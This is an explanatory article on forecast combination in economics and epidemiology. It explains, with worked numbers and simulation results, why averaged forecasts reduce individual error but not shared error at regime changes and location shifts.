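# Why combined forecasts fail together at regime changes

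## What combined forecasts and regime changes are

A combined forecast merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one, usually by taking their mean or median. Its members, the forecasts that go into it, may come from statistical models or from people. Economists call the result a consensus forecast, and epidemiologists call it an ensemble. The practice is common. For example, the American firm Blue Chip Economic Enterprises began publishing consensus forecasts of the economy in 1976, as Clemen noted in *Combining forecasts* (1989).

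In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than fifty years of research and concluded that combining forecasts improves substantially on the member forecasts, on average. Combining works less well at a regime change, which is a lasting, abrupt change in the process being forecast that makes past relationships misleading. Economists call this a structural break. When one happens, the members often miss in the same direction, and an average of forecasts that are all too low is also too low, however many there are. Averaging reduces individual error, the part of the miss that differs from member to member, but it doesn't reduce shared error, the part that all members have in common.

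### Ways of combining

The usual starting point is a 1906 weight-judging competition, where the statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (2014) reports that the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the mean was 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's weight. Galton favoured the median, which a few wild guesses barely affect. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. On Galton's data, trimming made the estimate less accurate because it moved it from the mean towards the median. One competition can't settle which method is better, and Wang and colleagues found little agreement in the literature on whether the mean or the median does better. The median and the trimmed mean are less sensitive than the plain mean to a few extreme forecasts, but none of the three helps when the middle of the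 group is wrong.

A different approach gives more weight to members with a better record. John Bates and Clive Granger proposed it in 1969, in a paper since reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001). They argued that choosing the better of two forecasts and discarding the other, as they observed most statisticians and businessmen do, wastes information, because the discarded forecast may use variables that the other ignores or assume a different form for the relationship. They proposed using past errors to set weights that minimize the variance of the combined error. If two unbiased forecasts have unrelated errors, and the errors of one have four times the variance of the other's, the forecast with the smaller error variance gets a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2.

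Weights of this kind depend on past rankings continuing to hold, which a regime change makes doubtful. Simple averages often beat them even in calmer conditions, and *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2019) tries to explain why.

Whatever the rule, combining forecasts works best when the members fall on opposite sides of the truth, so that their errors cancel. Wang and colleagues say this rarely happens in practice, because forecasters tend to use similar methods on overlapping information.

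### Gas, electricity and water, 1950–65

Bates and Granger's own data contain one of the lucky cases. They used two trend lines to forecast an output index for Britain's gas, electricity and water industries. The linear trend assumes that output grows by the same number of points each year, and the exponential trend assumes that it grows by the same percentage. Hendry and Clements (2002) recalculated the exercise in *Pooling of Forecasts*. For each year from 1950 to 1965, they fitted both trends to the data up to the year before, forecast one year ahead, and recorded the error as the actual figure minus the forecast. A positive error therefore means the forecast was too low.

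| Forecast | Sum of squared errors | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | 263.3 | +2.1 |
| Exponential trend | 84.4 | −1.1 |
| Mix: 0.16 linear, 0.84 exponential | 78.8 | −0.6 |
| Linear trend, bias corrected | 211.9 | +1.8 |
| Exponential trend, bias corrected | 77.0 | −0.1 |

The mix is more accurate than either trend alone, even though one trend is far worse than the other, because the linear trend was on average too low and the exponential trend too high. In 1964, for example, the linear trend was 6.1 points too low and the exponential trend 0.9 too high, and the mix missed by about 0.3. But in 1963 both were too low, by 8.8 and 2.8 points, and the mix missed by 3.7, more than the exponential trend alone.

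Two things limit what the example proves. First, the weight of 0.16 depends on the full set of errors, which nobody had in 1950. A plain fifty-fifty average would have scored about 110 on the same yearly errors, a good deal worse than the exponential trend alone. Second, the gain from combining disappears once the forecasts are corrected for bias. Hendry and Clements added to each forecast the average of that trend's errors up to then, which a forecaster could have done at the time. The corrected exponential trend scored 77.0, and no fixed mix of the two corrected trends, with positive weights on both, did better.

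Differencing, a cruder repair, cut the exponential trend's error by 30 percent, to 59.0, compared with 7 percent from mixing. It in effect starts each forecast from the latest observed level instead of a long fitted line. Such forecasts are break-robust, meaning that they cannot foresee a change but adapt quickly after one.

### Regime changes, location shifts and turning points

*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) describes structural breaks as changes after which past relationships are a poor basis for prediction. The Covid-19 lockdowns are an example. *Forecasting Challenges* (2022), by the Oxford research group Climate Econometrics, points out that earlier forecasts could not have allowed for the lockdowns' effects because the decisions to impose them had no precedent.

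Whether a break occurs also depends on the forecaster's model. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) shows that a model suffers no break if it includes a term for the change that switches on at the right date, but almost no forecaster has that term in advance.

A location shift is a regime change in which the average level or growth rate of a variable moves. American inflation, for example, averaged much higher in the 1970s than in the decades that followed. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, plots inflation forecasts from the Federal Reserve and from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists. Both were too low between 1970 and 1980, during a run of oil shocks, and then consistently too high for two decades. A location shift should produce long runs of errors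 with the same sign, because outcomes have moved to a new average while forecasts still rely on the old one. Clements and Hendry regard unanticipated location shifts as the main cause of forecast failure, and Castle and colleagues add that a wrong model, by itself, rarely causes it.

Many regime changes do much less harm. Around the mid-1980s, several American economic series became far less volatile, a change economists call the Great Moderation. A forecaster who failed to notice would have given ranges that were too wide, but would have had no reason to miss in the same direction year after year. Rossi shows that a model's forecasts can get better or worse without a break in its parameters, and that such a break doesn't always change their accuracy.

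A turning point is the moment a series changes direction, such as the start of a recession or the peak of an epidemic wave. It need not be a regime change. For example, a wave can peak because the virus runs short of people to infect, even if the way it spreads hasn't changed. An economy whose growth drops permanently from 3 percent to 1 percent has had a location shift but no turning point, because output keeps rising. Turning points are still hard to forecast. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* reports that the ensemble forecasts for 2020 to 2022 were generally close to the data but tended to overshoot the peaks and undershoot the start and end of waves.

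Confusing the three leads to wrong conclusions from good data. A study of recessions covers turning points, where forecasts may fail because ordinary downturns are hard to date, even though the underlying process hasn't changed. A study may also find that a combined forecast survived a "break" that changed only volatility and never threatened the forecast's accuracy. Hendry and Clements write that when a break comes after forecasts have been issued, all methods fail, usually in the same direction, but in later periods some recover while others keep failing. A good result in the second year after a break is therefore weak evidence of how a forecast performed in the first month.

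### Keeping score

Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. For the sixteen forecasts of British output, it is 16.5 for the linear trend, 5.3 for the exponential trend and 4.9 for the mix. Squaring gives large misses more weight. One miss of ten points adds as much to the total as a hundred misses of one point, so a single break can account for most of the error in an otherwise good decade. Mean squared error is the sum of the scatter of the errors around their average and the square of that average, which is called the squared bias. About 4.4 of the linear trend's 16.5 is squared bias.

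Many forecasts state a range as well as a number. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated range, and good 95% intervals should contain about 95% of outcomes. A forecaster can achieve high coverage just by stating very wide ranges, so epidemiologists use a score that also penalizes wide ranges.

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains how the weighted interval score works. The score for a single interval is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The penalty is proportional to how far outside the outcome falls, and it is steeper for more confident intervals, at ten times the distance for an 80% interval and forty times for a 95% interval. Suppose a hospital's 80% interval for beds needed runs from 50 to 100. If it needs 80 beds, the score is 50. If it needs 110,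 the score is 50 plus ten times ten, or 150. The weighted interval score averages the scores for several intervals and the error of the median forecast, with weights that keep the steep penalties from dominating. For a forecast that is only a single number, it equals the absolute error. It remains the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting, according to *EpiFlow* (2026).

Mean squared error and the weighted interval score depend on the scale of the data, so a big epidemic wave raises every forecast's score. Evaluators therefore compare forecasts with a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the recent trend continues". The baseline for American Covid-19 forecasts used the latest week's count as its central prediction for each of the next four weeks. A relative score below one means a forecast beat the baseline.

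If a combined forecast does well for nine years and fails in the tenth, its average score over the ten years may still look respectable. Rossi recommends local measures of performance rather than long-run averages in such unstable settings.

### Relative and absolute accuracy

At a regime change, a combined forecast can be more accurate than its members and still not be accurate enough to act on. How accurate it needs to be depends on what the user has to decide.

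A forecast can score better than another and still be a poor guide to decisions, as an invented case from Bracher and colleagues shows. Two forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed on a certain day centre on 60 and 80, but the hospital turns out to need 190. The higher forecast scores clearly better, with a weighted interval score of 87.8 against 103.9 (lower is better). Yet a manager who trusted it and prepared for its pessimistic scenario would have had 128 beds for 190 patients.

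Forecasts of Covid-19 cases show that an ensemble can outperform its members and still perform poorly. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the American ensemble was generally the most reliable forecast. But in November 2020, as the winter wave began, its 95% intervals covered less than half of the outcomes even one week ahead. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that ensembles performed very well against their members in early 2021. Over the full study, which began in October 2020, the ensemble's case forecasts three and four weeks ahead still failed to beat a baseline that carried the last observation forward.

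Another way to judge a forecast is to compare it with its own past performance. Clements and Hendry describe tests that compare a model's new errors with the errors expected from its earlier fit to the data. If the new errors are significantly worse, this counts as a forecast breakdown. Planners have particular reason to care about this comparison because they base their safety margins on the accuracy they are used to.

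The distinction also helps explain an apparent contradiction in the literature. Wang and colleagues list structural breaks among the common reasons for combining forecasts, because members adapt to change at different speeds. Hendry and Clements also find that averaging often helps when there are breaks, but they doubt that it will improve much on the best individual forecast when a break occurs unexpectedly within the forecast period. Both views can be right, because averaging may be a sensible policy over many years, most of them without breaks, and still give a badly wrong forecast in the month when accuracy matters most.

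Two questions therefore apply to any record of a combined forecast at a regime change: how large was the forecast's error, and did any single member or a simple baseline do better? In a large enough group, some member will nearly always have come closer than the average, often by luck. Picking that member afterwards uses the same hindsight that produced the weight of 0.16, so a better member is a real alternative only if someone could have chosen it before the break.

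## Theory: which errors averaging removes and which it keeps

A short formula gives the expected error of an average forecast. Suppose each member's error has two parts. One part, b, is the same for every member: if a location shift leaves all the forecasts three points too low, b is 3. The other part varies between members and from one occasion to the next. It is zero on average and has variance s², and r is the correlation between any two members' varying parts. The mean squared error of an average of n members is then:

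b² + rs² + (1 − r)s²/n

The average's error is b plus the mean of the n varying parts, so its mean squared error is b² plus the variance of that mean. That variance is the sum of n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs², divided by n², which simplifies to the last two terms of the formula.

Only the last term, the individual error, shrinks as members join. The other two terms are shared error, but they show different patterns in a track record. The errors behind rs² make most members' forecasts too high on one occasion and too low on another, as mild and harsh winters might do to forecasts of gas demand. The error b keeps its sign until the forecasters change their methods or the process shifts back.

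### Twenty members before and after a shift

The table sets s at 1 and r at 0.3, an illustrative value.

| Members | Mean squared error, no shift (b = 0) | Mean squared error after a shift (b = 3) | Effective number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 9.44 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.335 | 9.335 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.307 | 9.307 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 0.3 | 9.3 | 3.3 |

With twenty members, averaging removes 0.665 from the error in both columns. That is about two-thirds of a single member's error without a shift, but less than 7 percent after one. The average still has a lower expected error than a single member after the shift, but its error has grown about 28-fold, compared with tenfold for a single member.

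This matters to anyone who sets safety margins by past accuracy. Before the shift, a typical miss (the square root of the mean squared error) is 1 for a single forecaster and 0.58 for the average. A miss of 3 is therefore three times the usual size for someone who relied on one forecaster, and more than five times for someone who relied on the average.

Changing the weights doesn't remove b. If every forecast's error contains b and the weights add up to one, the weighted average of the errors also contains b. A bias correction can remove b, but only once there are some errors to estimate it from.

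The last column gives the number of members with unrelated errors that would do as well as the actual group when b is zero. The formula is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which gives about 3 for twenty members and can never exceed 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this kind of equivalence in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that positive dependence can make information much less precise, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, extended the idea to experts' probabilities, where the equivalent number can sometimes be calculated exactly and otherwise can only be bounded above and below. The shift reduces the number further. When b is 3, an average of twenty members does only about as well as 1.07 members with unrelated errors of the same size.

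If the varying parts follow a normal distribution, the formula implies that about 30 percent of members come closer to the outcome than the average does on a typical occasion without a shift. After the shift about half of them do, because nearly every member whose forecast differs from the average in the right direction beats the average. When the average misses by 3, the best of the twenty will typically miss by only about 1.4, even though that member has no more skill than the others.

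### Disagreement doesn't register a common shift

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an identity that holds without any assumption about correlations. On any single occasion, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the member forecasts minus their spread, which is their average squared distance from their own mean.

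Suppose three economists forecast inflation of 2, 3 and 4 percent. Their mean forecast is 3 percent and the variance of their forecasts is 0.67. If inflation turns out to be 3.5 percent, the economists' average squared error is 0.92 and the mean forecast's is 0.25, so averaging removes 73 percent of the squared error. If inflation turns out to be 8 percent, the economists' average squared error is 25.67 and the mean forecast's is 25. Averaging again removes 0.67, but that is now less than 3 percent of the squared error.

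Each member's error is the mean forecast's error plus the member's deviation from the mean forecast. When we square this sum and average over the members, the cross term vanishes because the deviations sum to zero, leaving the mean forecast's squared error plus the average squared deviation. The mean forecast's squared error therefore can't exceed the members' average squared error, though it can exceed the best member's.

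Spread depends only on the forecasts, so it doesn't change with the outcome. It also doesn't change when a common mistake shifts every forecast by the same amount. In the twenty-member example, the expected spread is 0.665 with or without the shift, which is exactly the amount of error that averaging removes.

A forecaster can calculate spread in advance because it doesn't depend on the outcome. Krogh and Vedelsby proposed using it to find the cases where a group of neural networks is likely to be wrong. When they trained five networks to approximate a square wave, the networks' disagreement followed their error quite closely. But their theory assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, which is false after a regime change. They also warn that low disagreement doesn't imply low error, and that networks with a strong common bias will tend to agree even on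 cases unlike those they trained on. A large spread, however, always means that the members' average error is large.

The identity also explains the usual advice to combine diverse forecasts. *Forecast with Forecasts* (2020) applies it to time series and shows that, of two combinations whose members are equally accurate on average, the more diverse one has the lower error. The condition of equal accuracy matters because an eccentric member increases the spread but usually also increases the members' average error. It improves the combination only if the spread grows by more than the average error. At a regime change, the relevant diversity is in how members respond to the change.

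### Shifts that only some models miss

Hendry and Clements analyse which breaks cause forecasts to miss together. They start from the result that no forecast has a lower mean squared error than one from the correct model of a stable process, if both use the same information. The gains from combining must therefore come from models that are wrong or badly estimated, or from processes that change. They set estimation aside and study the other two.

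In the basic case, two economists forecast a quantity that depends on two variables, w and z. One economist's model uses only w, and the other's uses only z. Both models have fitted the past reasonably well. Then the average level of z rises.

The algebra is easier to follow with numbers. Let the target be w plus z plus noise, where w and z are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. These are the mean squared errors after rises in z of different sizes:

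| Rise in z | Model with w only | Model with z only | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 3.25 |

The model without z misses the whole rise. The average misses half of it, so the rise adds only a quarter as much to its squared error. The average beats both models after a small shift, but the model with z does better after a large one. Nobody knew beforehand, however, that z would be the variable that shifted. Hendry and Clements describe averaging as a kind of insurance against ending up with the worst forecast.

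In a larger group of equally weighted models, the average misses a fraction of the shift equal to the share of models that leave out the shifted variable, z. If five of twenty models leave out z, the average misses a quarter of the shift, which adds one sixteenth of the squared shift to the squared error. If all twenty leave it out, the average misses the whole shift, and b equals the shift.

If w and z have usually risen together, the model with only z attributes some of the effect of w to z. When z then rises alone, that model's forecast is too high and the forecast from the model with only w is too low, so the errors offset each other. If w and z have usually moved in opposite directions, the same rise in z leaves both forecasts too low. The same shift can therefore produce cancelling or shared errors, depending on a past correlation that neither forecaster may have examined.

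This protection also depends on the forecast horizon. In this set-up the target responds to last period's z, so the model that includes z already has the new value when it makes its forecast. Over a longer horizon it would also have to forecast z, and would avoid the miss only if it predicted the shift.

Averaging also reduces the error from the opposite mistake, which is including a variable that has no effect on the target. If that variable shifts, the model's forecast moves but the target doesn't, and the average moves by only a fraction as much. Over a long record, z may shift one year and w several years later, so each model does well for a time and then badly. Hendry and Clements show that the average can then have the best record overall.

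A better remedy, where possible, is to put w and z into the same model. Hendry and Clements expect this pooling of information to beat pooling of forecasts when the break is in one of the explanatory variables, but not when it is in the target's own equation.

### Shifts that every model misses

Suppose the target rises by 3 after the economists publish, for a reason unrelated to w or z. Both models miss the full 3, and so does their average. Hendry and Clements write that averaging "will neither resolve nor exacerbate that problem". In the formula, this is the case b = 3.

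Clements and Hendry add that a shift in a variable unknowingly omitted from all the models has the same effect. They compare averaging forecasts with holding a portfolio of shares, where diversification reduces the risks specific to each company but gives little protection against a shock that hits them all.

Clements and Hendry warn against averaging over a very large number of models to include every variable that could matter, because if only a few do, the many models without them dilute the useful ones. They think choosing which models to include is the most important decision, and recommend adding break-robust versions of the main models to the pool.

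### The periods after the shift

Clements and Hendry show that any model that predicts a variable will return to its old long-run average makes long runs of same-sign errors after a location shift.

For example, a series might have a long-run average of 2 and close half of any gap to that average each period. If the average then jumps to 6, the series, ignoring noise, climbs from 2 to 4, 5, 5.5 and 5.75 over the next four periods. The table compares a model that still uses the old average, a "no change" forecast that repeats the latest value, and the mean of the two.

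| Period after the shift | Outcome | Miss of the reverting model | Miss of "no change" | Miss of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.13 |

In the first period, the simple rule, the reverting model and their average all miss by the same amount. After that, the simple rule recovers and the reverting model doesn't. The average recovers only partly because half of it is still the reverting model. A combined forecast made mostly of reverting models would recover more slowly than this average.

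In calm periods the ranking reverses. With a noise variance of 1, the mean squared error is 1 for the reverting model, 1.33 for "no change" and 1.08 for the average. Over twenty calm periods followed by the four in the table, the expected squared errors add up to 40 for the reverting model, 37.3 for "no change" and 35.1 for the average. The average has the lowest total even though, in every period, one or the other of its two members has a lower expected error.

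Hendry and Clements argue that in situations like this, where the models switch rank, averaging does better over the long run, though not necessarily within each part of it. The result also depends on how often shifts occur. With a hundred calm periods before the same four, the reverting model would do slightly better overall.

A forecaster who estimated weights during the calm periods would give little or no weight to "no change", because the reverting model already contains all the useful information in that forecast. Hendry and Clements use this to reject the rule of pooling only forecasts that add information to the others. After a break, the forecast that seemed redundant may be the useful one. Wang and colleagues also say that structural changes tend to hurt sophisticated weighting schemes more than simple averages, although they mention weights that change over time as another way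 to cope.

### Combining probabilities

An average of probabilities is also limited to the range of the members' forecasts, as Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) point out in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. If ten economists put the chance of a recession at between 5 and 20 percent, no average of their figures can exceed 20 percent, however good their combined evidence is.

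Whether the combined forecast should exceed 20 percent depends on how much of the forecasters' evidence is the same. Satopää and colleagues give the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and it comes up heads. Anyone who sees the flip should assign a probability of 2/3 to the coin being two-headed. If two people saw the same flip, the right combined probability is still 2/3. If they saw separate flips of the coin, both heads, it is 4/5. Both people report 2/3 in either case, so we can't tell from their reports alone which combined probability is right.

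When members hold separate evidence, the average is too cautious. Forecasters often correct for this by extremizing, or moving the average probability closer to 0 or 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests, as a rule of thumb, averaging when evidence overlaps heavily and doing something closer to adding it up when it doesn't. It also describes averaging the log-odds and then extremizing as a state-of-the-art method. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't.) According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast of a team that works closely together needs little extremizing, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot.

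For rare events, even the direction in which to adjust the average is uncertain. Suppose recessions begin in 5 percent of years, and two economists with separate evidence each forecast a 20 percent chance of one. Both have evidence that a recession is more likely than usual, and together their evidence implies a probability of about 54 percent. A common extremizing rule doubles the log-odds of the average, which moves it towards 0 or 100 percent, whichever is nearer, and so lowers 20 percent to 6 percent. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) instead defines extremizing as a move away from the prior, the probability before anyone saw evidence. With a prior of 5 percent, that raises the forecast above 20 percent.

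Extremizing does harm when forecasters share a mistake. Suppose ten forecasters put the chance of a recession at 10 percent because they all rely on the same historical relationship, which no longer holds. Their forecasts then amount to one piece of evidence rather than ten. Extremizing by doubling the log-odds lowers the figure to 1.2 percent. If the recession comes, the squared error rises from 0.81 to 0.98, and the penalty under a logarithmic score nearly doubles.

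The theory of Satopää and colleagues doesn't cover a regime change that makes a whole group's probabilities wrong at once, because it assumes that each forecaster is calibrated, so that events given a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. A degree of extremizing that worked well in a calm period may therefore be too strong when the regime changes. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis showing that extremizing is not always appropriate when combining forecasts of yes-or-no events.

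### Combining ranges

When members give full distributions or intervals, there are two simple ways to average them. One is to average the probabilities the members assign to each outcome. The other is to average their quantiles, so that the combined 5th percentile, for example, is the mean of the members' 5th percentiles.

Wang and colleagues explain that when probabilities are averaged, the variance of the combined forecast is the average of the members' variances plus the spread of their central forecasts. In contrast, Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, shows that the variance of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the members are.

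Suppose two economists forecast inflation with normal distributions that have a standard deviation of 1 point, one centred on 2 percent and the other on 6. Averaging the quantiles gives a 90% interval from about 2.4 to 5.6 percent. This interval is as wide as each economist's own and excludes the second economist's central forecast. Averaging the probabilities gives an interval from about 0.7 to 7.3 percent.

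Cooke compared the methods on 49 studies in which 530 experts had given ranges for 580 quantities whose true values were known. A statistical test rejected the accuracy of the quantile average in 28 studies and of the equally weighted probability average in 2. This is strong evidence that quantile averages of experts' judgments are often overconfident. The studies don't isolate regime changes, so they can't show how much worse the overconfidence gets when one occurs.

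*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that both methods give the same mean but that the quantile average always has the lower variance, which can make it the better forecast. Wang and colleagues note that if each member's range is already well calibrated, averaging probabilities may make the combined range too wide. Averaging quantiles partly trades some protection when the members disagree for tighter ranges in ordinary times.

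Neither method protects against a shift that no member expects. If both economists centre their forecasts on 2 percent, both methods give a 90% interval from about 0.4 to 3.6 percent, and inflation of 6 percent is far outside it. Averaging probabilities widens the interval only by as much as the members disagree, and the Krogh and Vedelsby identity shows that their disagreement can stay the same when they are all wrong together.

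### How often breaks are shared

All these results depend on how the members' errors are related, which forecasters often don't know. de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, ask what a decision-maker should do when the reliability of each source is known but the correlation between sources is not. If there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff uses only one source. More complicated decisions call for several sources, but the structure of the decision limits how many. These strategies guard against the worst possible correlation, so a planner who thinks that correlation is unlikely still has good reason to average.

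Hendry and Clements give a reason to expect mostly breaks whose errors averaging can reduce. They argue that many variables usually affect a target, so shifts in those variables should be far more frequent than shifts in the target's own equation. This is plausible, but they give no count to support it. They also don't account for the size of the shifts, and one large error shared by all the forecasts can outweigh many small ones.

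The same event can belong to either class, depending on the forecasters' models. A jump in energy prices is a shift in an explanatory variable if some of the models include energy, and a shared miss if none do. We can't determine from algebra alone how often real forecasters all miss the same thing.

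## Simulation studies of artificial breaks

In a simulation, researchers write the rule that generates the data, so they know when a break comes and how large it is. They then repeat the forecasting exercise hundreds or thousands of times on fresh random draws. The results show what happens when forecasters have to estimate their models and weights from short samples, which the algebra mostly leaves out. Simulations can't measure how often real forecasters all miss the same thing, because the researchers choose how often the simulated ones do.

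### The same shift with opposite results

Hendry and Clements simulated their two economists, one using only w and the other only z, 50,000 times for each setting. The target is again w plus z plus noise. The economists fit their models to 20 observations, and then the mean of z rises by 1, its usual standard deviation, in the forecast period. The two settings below differ only in whether w and z had tended to move together or in opposite directions. A positive average error means the forecast was too low.

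| Past correlation of w and z | Average error, w only | Average error, z only | Mean squared error, w only | Mean squared error, z only | Mean squared error, average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.75 | 1.00 | −1.12 | 1.64 | 2.52 | 0.31 |
| −0.75 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.64 | 2.54 | 1.94 |

As the theory predicts, the past correlation affects the forecasts by biasing the second economist's estimate of the coefficient on z, which is truly 1. When the correlation is positive, the estimate is 2.13, and the second economist's model overshoots by about as much as the first's undershoots. When the correlation is negative, the estimate is −0.12, and both models miss the rise.

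The shift accounts for only part of the contrast. Hendry and Clements's formulas imply that without it the average's error would be about 0.27 in the first setting and 0.76 in the second, compared with 0.60 in both for the model with w. So in the second setting, where the correlation is negative, the average was the worse choice even without the shift. The shift adds very little to the average's error in the first setting and more than 1 in the second. When the rise in z is twice as large, the average's error is 0.37 in the first setting and 5.38 in the second, while the better model's error is about 4.6 in both.

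Hendry and Clements also tried weights chosen to minimize past squared error. These did slightly worse than the plain average in the first setting (0.34) but better than either model in the second (1.49). In the second setting, the model with w had a weight of 1.11 and the other had −0.11. A negative weight can offset errors of the same sign, which an ordinary average can't do.

### Shifts outside every model

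In another set of experiments, the target jumps by 0.8 for a reason unrelated to w or z, and the economists have only two observations from after the jump when they refit their models. With a positive correlation, both models and their average are too low by about 0.73. The average still has the lowest mean squared error, at 0.84 compared with 1.19 and 1.80 for the two models. But its error is nearly three times as large as in a comparable experiment without a jump, while the better model's error is roughly twice as large. With five observations from after the jump, all three forecasts are still too low by about 0.6.

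The result is similar when the shift is in a variable that neither model includes. After a shift of 1, the average has an error of 2.03 and the better model has an error of 2.65. After a shift of 2, the errors are 4.73 and 5.35. The average's error is 0.62 lower both times, but it more than doubles with the larger shift. Hendry and Clements count these as successes for combining, which is true only of relative accuracy.

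Zhao (2015), in *The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments*, generated forecast errors directly instead of building models. Each error combines a shock common to all forecasters, a bias and individual noise. In one exercise, unusually large common shocks occur in 5 or 20 percent of periods. With thirty forecasters and the largest, most frequent shocks, Zhao's settings imply that the common shock makes up about 98 percent of the simple average's expected squared error, so reweighting the forecasters could remove at most the other 2 percent. The only method Zhao tried that consistently beat the simple average in this exercise weights forecasters in inverse proportion to their recent squared errors, and it improved on the average by only a few percent.

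### The forecast combination puzzle

The economists James Stock and Mark Watson coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple averages beat sophisticated weights that adapt to past performance. This seems odd because simple averages ignore the forecasters' records.

Part of the explanation is error in estimating the weights, which occurs even without breaks. In Zhao's simplest exercise, all forecasters are equally accurate and nothing changes, so equal weights are the right ones. Any method that estimates weights will give some forecasters more weight just because they were lucky. AFTER, an algorithm that updates each forecaster's weight every period and cuts it sharply after a large error, was affected most. With thirty forecasters, its mean squared error could be five to ten times that of the simple average.

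Breaks can also make forecasters' past records misleading. In another of Zhao's exercises, thirty forecasters all err in the same direction, by 1 to 2 points on average. Halfway through, each gets a new bias from the same range. The group's average bias stays near 1.5, so the break changes which forecasters are best but not how well the simple average does. Relative to the simple average, the error of one version of AFTER rose by more than 30 percent just after the break, and 120 periods later it was still about 10 percent above its old level. The relative error of the inverse-error weights rose by only 4 percent and then recovered. Over the whole run, both methods still beat the simple average slightly, because favouring the least biased forecasters helps when everyone is biased in the same direction.

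Qian and colleagues simulated a series that depends on its last four values for 50 periods, then on its last two, then on only the last one. They combined forecasts from six models, which use between one and six past values. When they calculated the weights from the whole record, inverse-error weights did 0.5 percent worse than the simple average, regression weights 2.6 percent worse and AFTER 4.7 percent worse. When they used only the latest 20 periods, AFTER did 4.8 percent better than the simple average and inverse-error weights 2 percent better. Regression weights did 64 percent worse, though that figure is very imprecise. Twenty periods are too few to estimate six regression weights well.

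Zhao, in contrast, found that shorter windows did little to help AFTER, probably because the window limits only the data used to measure each forecaster's recent accuracy, while the old weights carry over. Zhao recommends periodically resetting the weights to equal, and sorting forecasters into a few groups of similar accuracy to reduce the number of weights to estimate.

The economist Dirk Ulbricht argued in *It is not structural breaks that earn average forecasts their fame*, which uses a real-time experiment, that breaks don't explain the success of averages. His earlier thesis, *Combined Forecasts and Forecast Breakdown Preselection* (2008), had described combining as a hedge against structural change, because a break may push the errors of different models in different directions.

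The simulations give him some support. Simple averages beat estimated weights in Zhao's stable exercise. In Hendry and Clements's experiments without a shift, they also beat both models when w and z were positively correlated. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, the simple average's advantage under breaks was less than 5 percent, and two of the three competing methods outperformed it once they used only recent data. Hendry and Clements show that breaks can favour averaging, but this doesn't mean breaks account for most of its reputation.

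Qian and colleagues suggest that simple averages may look good partly because someone has already removed the weak models. In a simulation without breaks, they ranked candidate models and combined only the best ones. AFTER beat the simple average by 5.5 percent when they kept the top 80 percent of the models, but by only 0.2 percent when they kept the top 10 percent. They also suspect publication bias, since researchers tend not to dwell on simple averages that did badly.

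### Repairs that lean on recent data

Better weights can't help much if every member is still forecasting the old level, so the members themselves have to adapt. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, tested four ways to make them adapt.

A rolling window fits the model to only the latest observations, 20 or 60 in the tests. Once the whole window falls after the break, the old level no longer affects the forecast.

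Exponential down-weighting keeps all the data but weights each observation a fixed percentage less than the one after it. The slow version uses 5 percent. The fast version averages three forecasts that use 10, 20 and 30 percent.

Averaging over windows means fitting the model once for every possible starting date and taking the mean of the forecasts. The result is a combined forecast whose members respond to a break at different speeds.

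Break monitoring keeps a running total of the forecast errors, in which random errors tend to cancel and errors in the same direction accumulate. When the total crosses a limit, the forecaster declares a break. Five periods later, the forecaster starts shifting weight from the model fitted to all the data to one fitted only to data after the detected break. In the tests, this shift takes 20 or 60 periods.

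An invented case shows how quickly these methods adapt. Suppose a series varies around a steady average for 100 periods, the average then jumps for good, and each forecast is just a weighted average of past data. Ignoring noise, each method still misses this share of the jump:

| Method | No new observations | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, equal weights | 100% | 99% | 95% | 83% |
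| 60-period window | 100% | 98% | 92% | 67% |
| 20-period window | 100% | 95% | 75% | 0% |
| Average over all windows | 100% | 95% | 81% | 54% |
| Slow down-weighting | 100% | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| Fast down-weighting | 100% | 80% | 36% | 4% |

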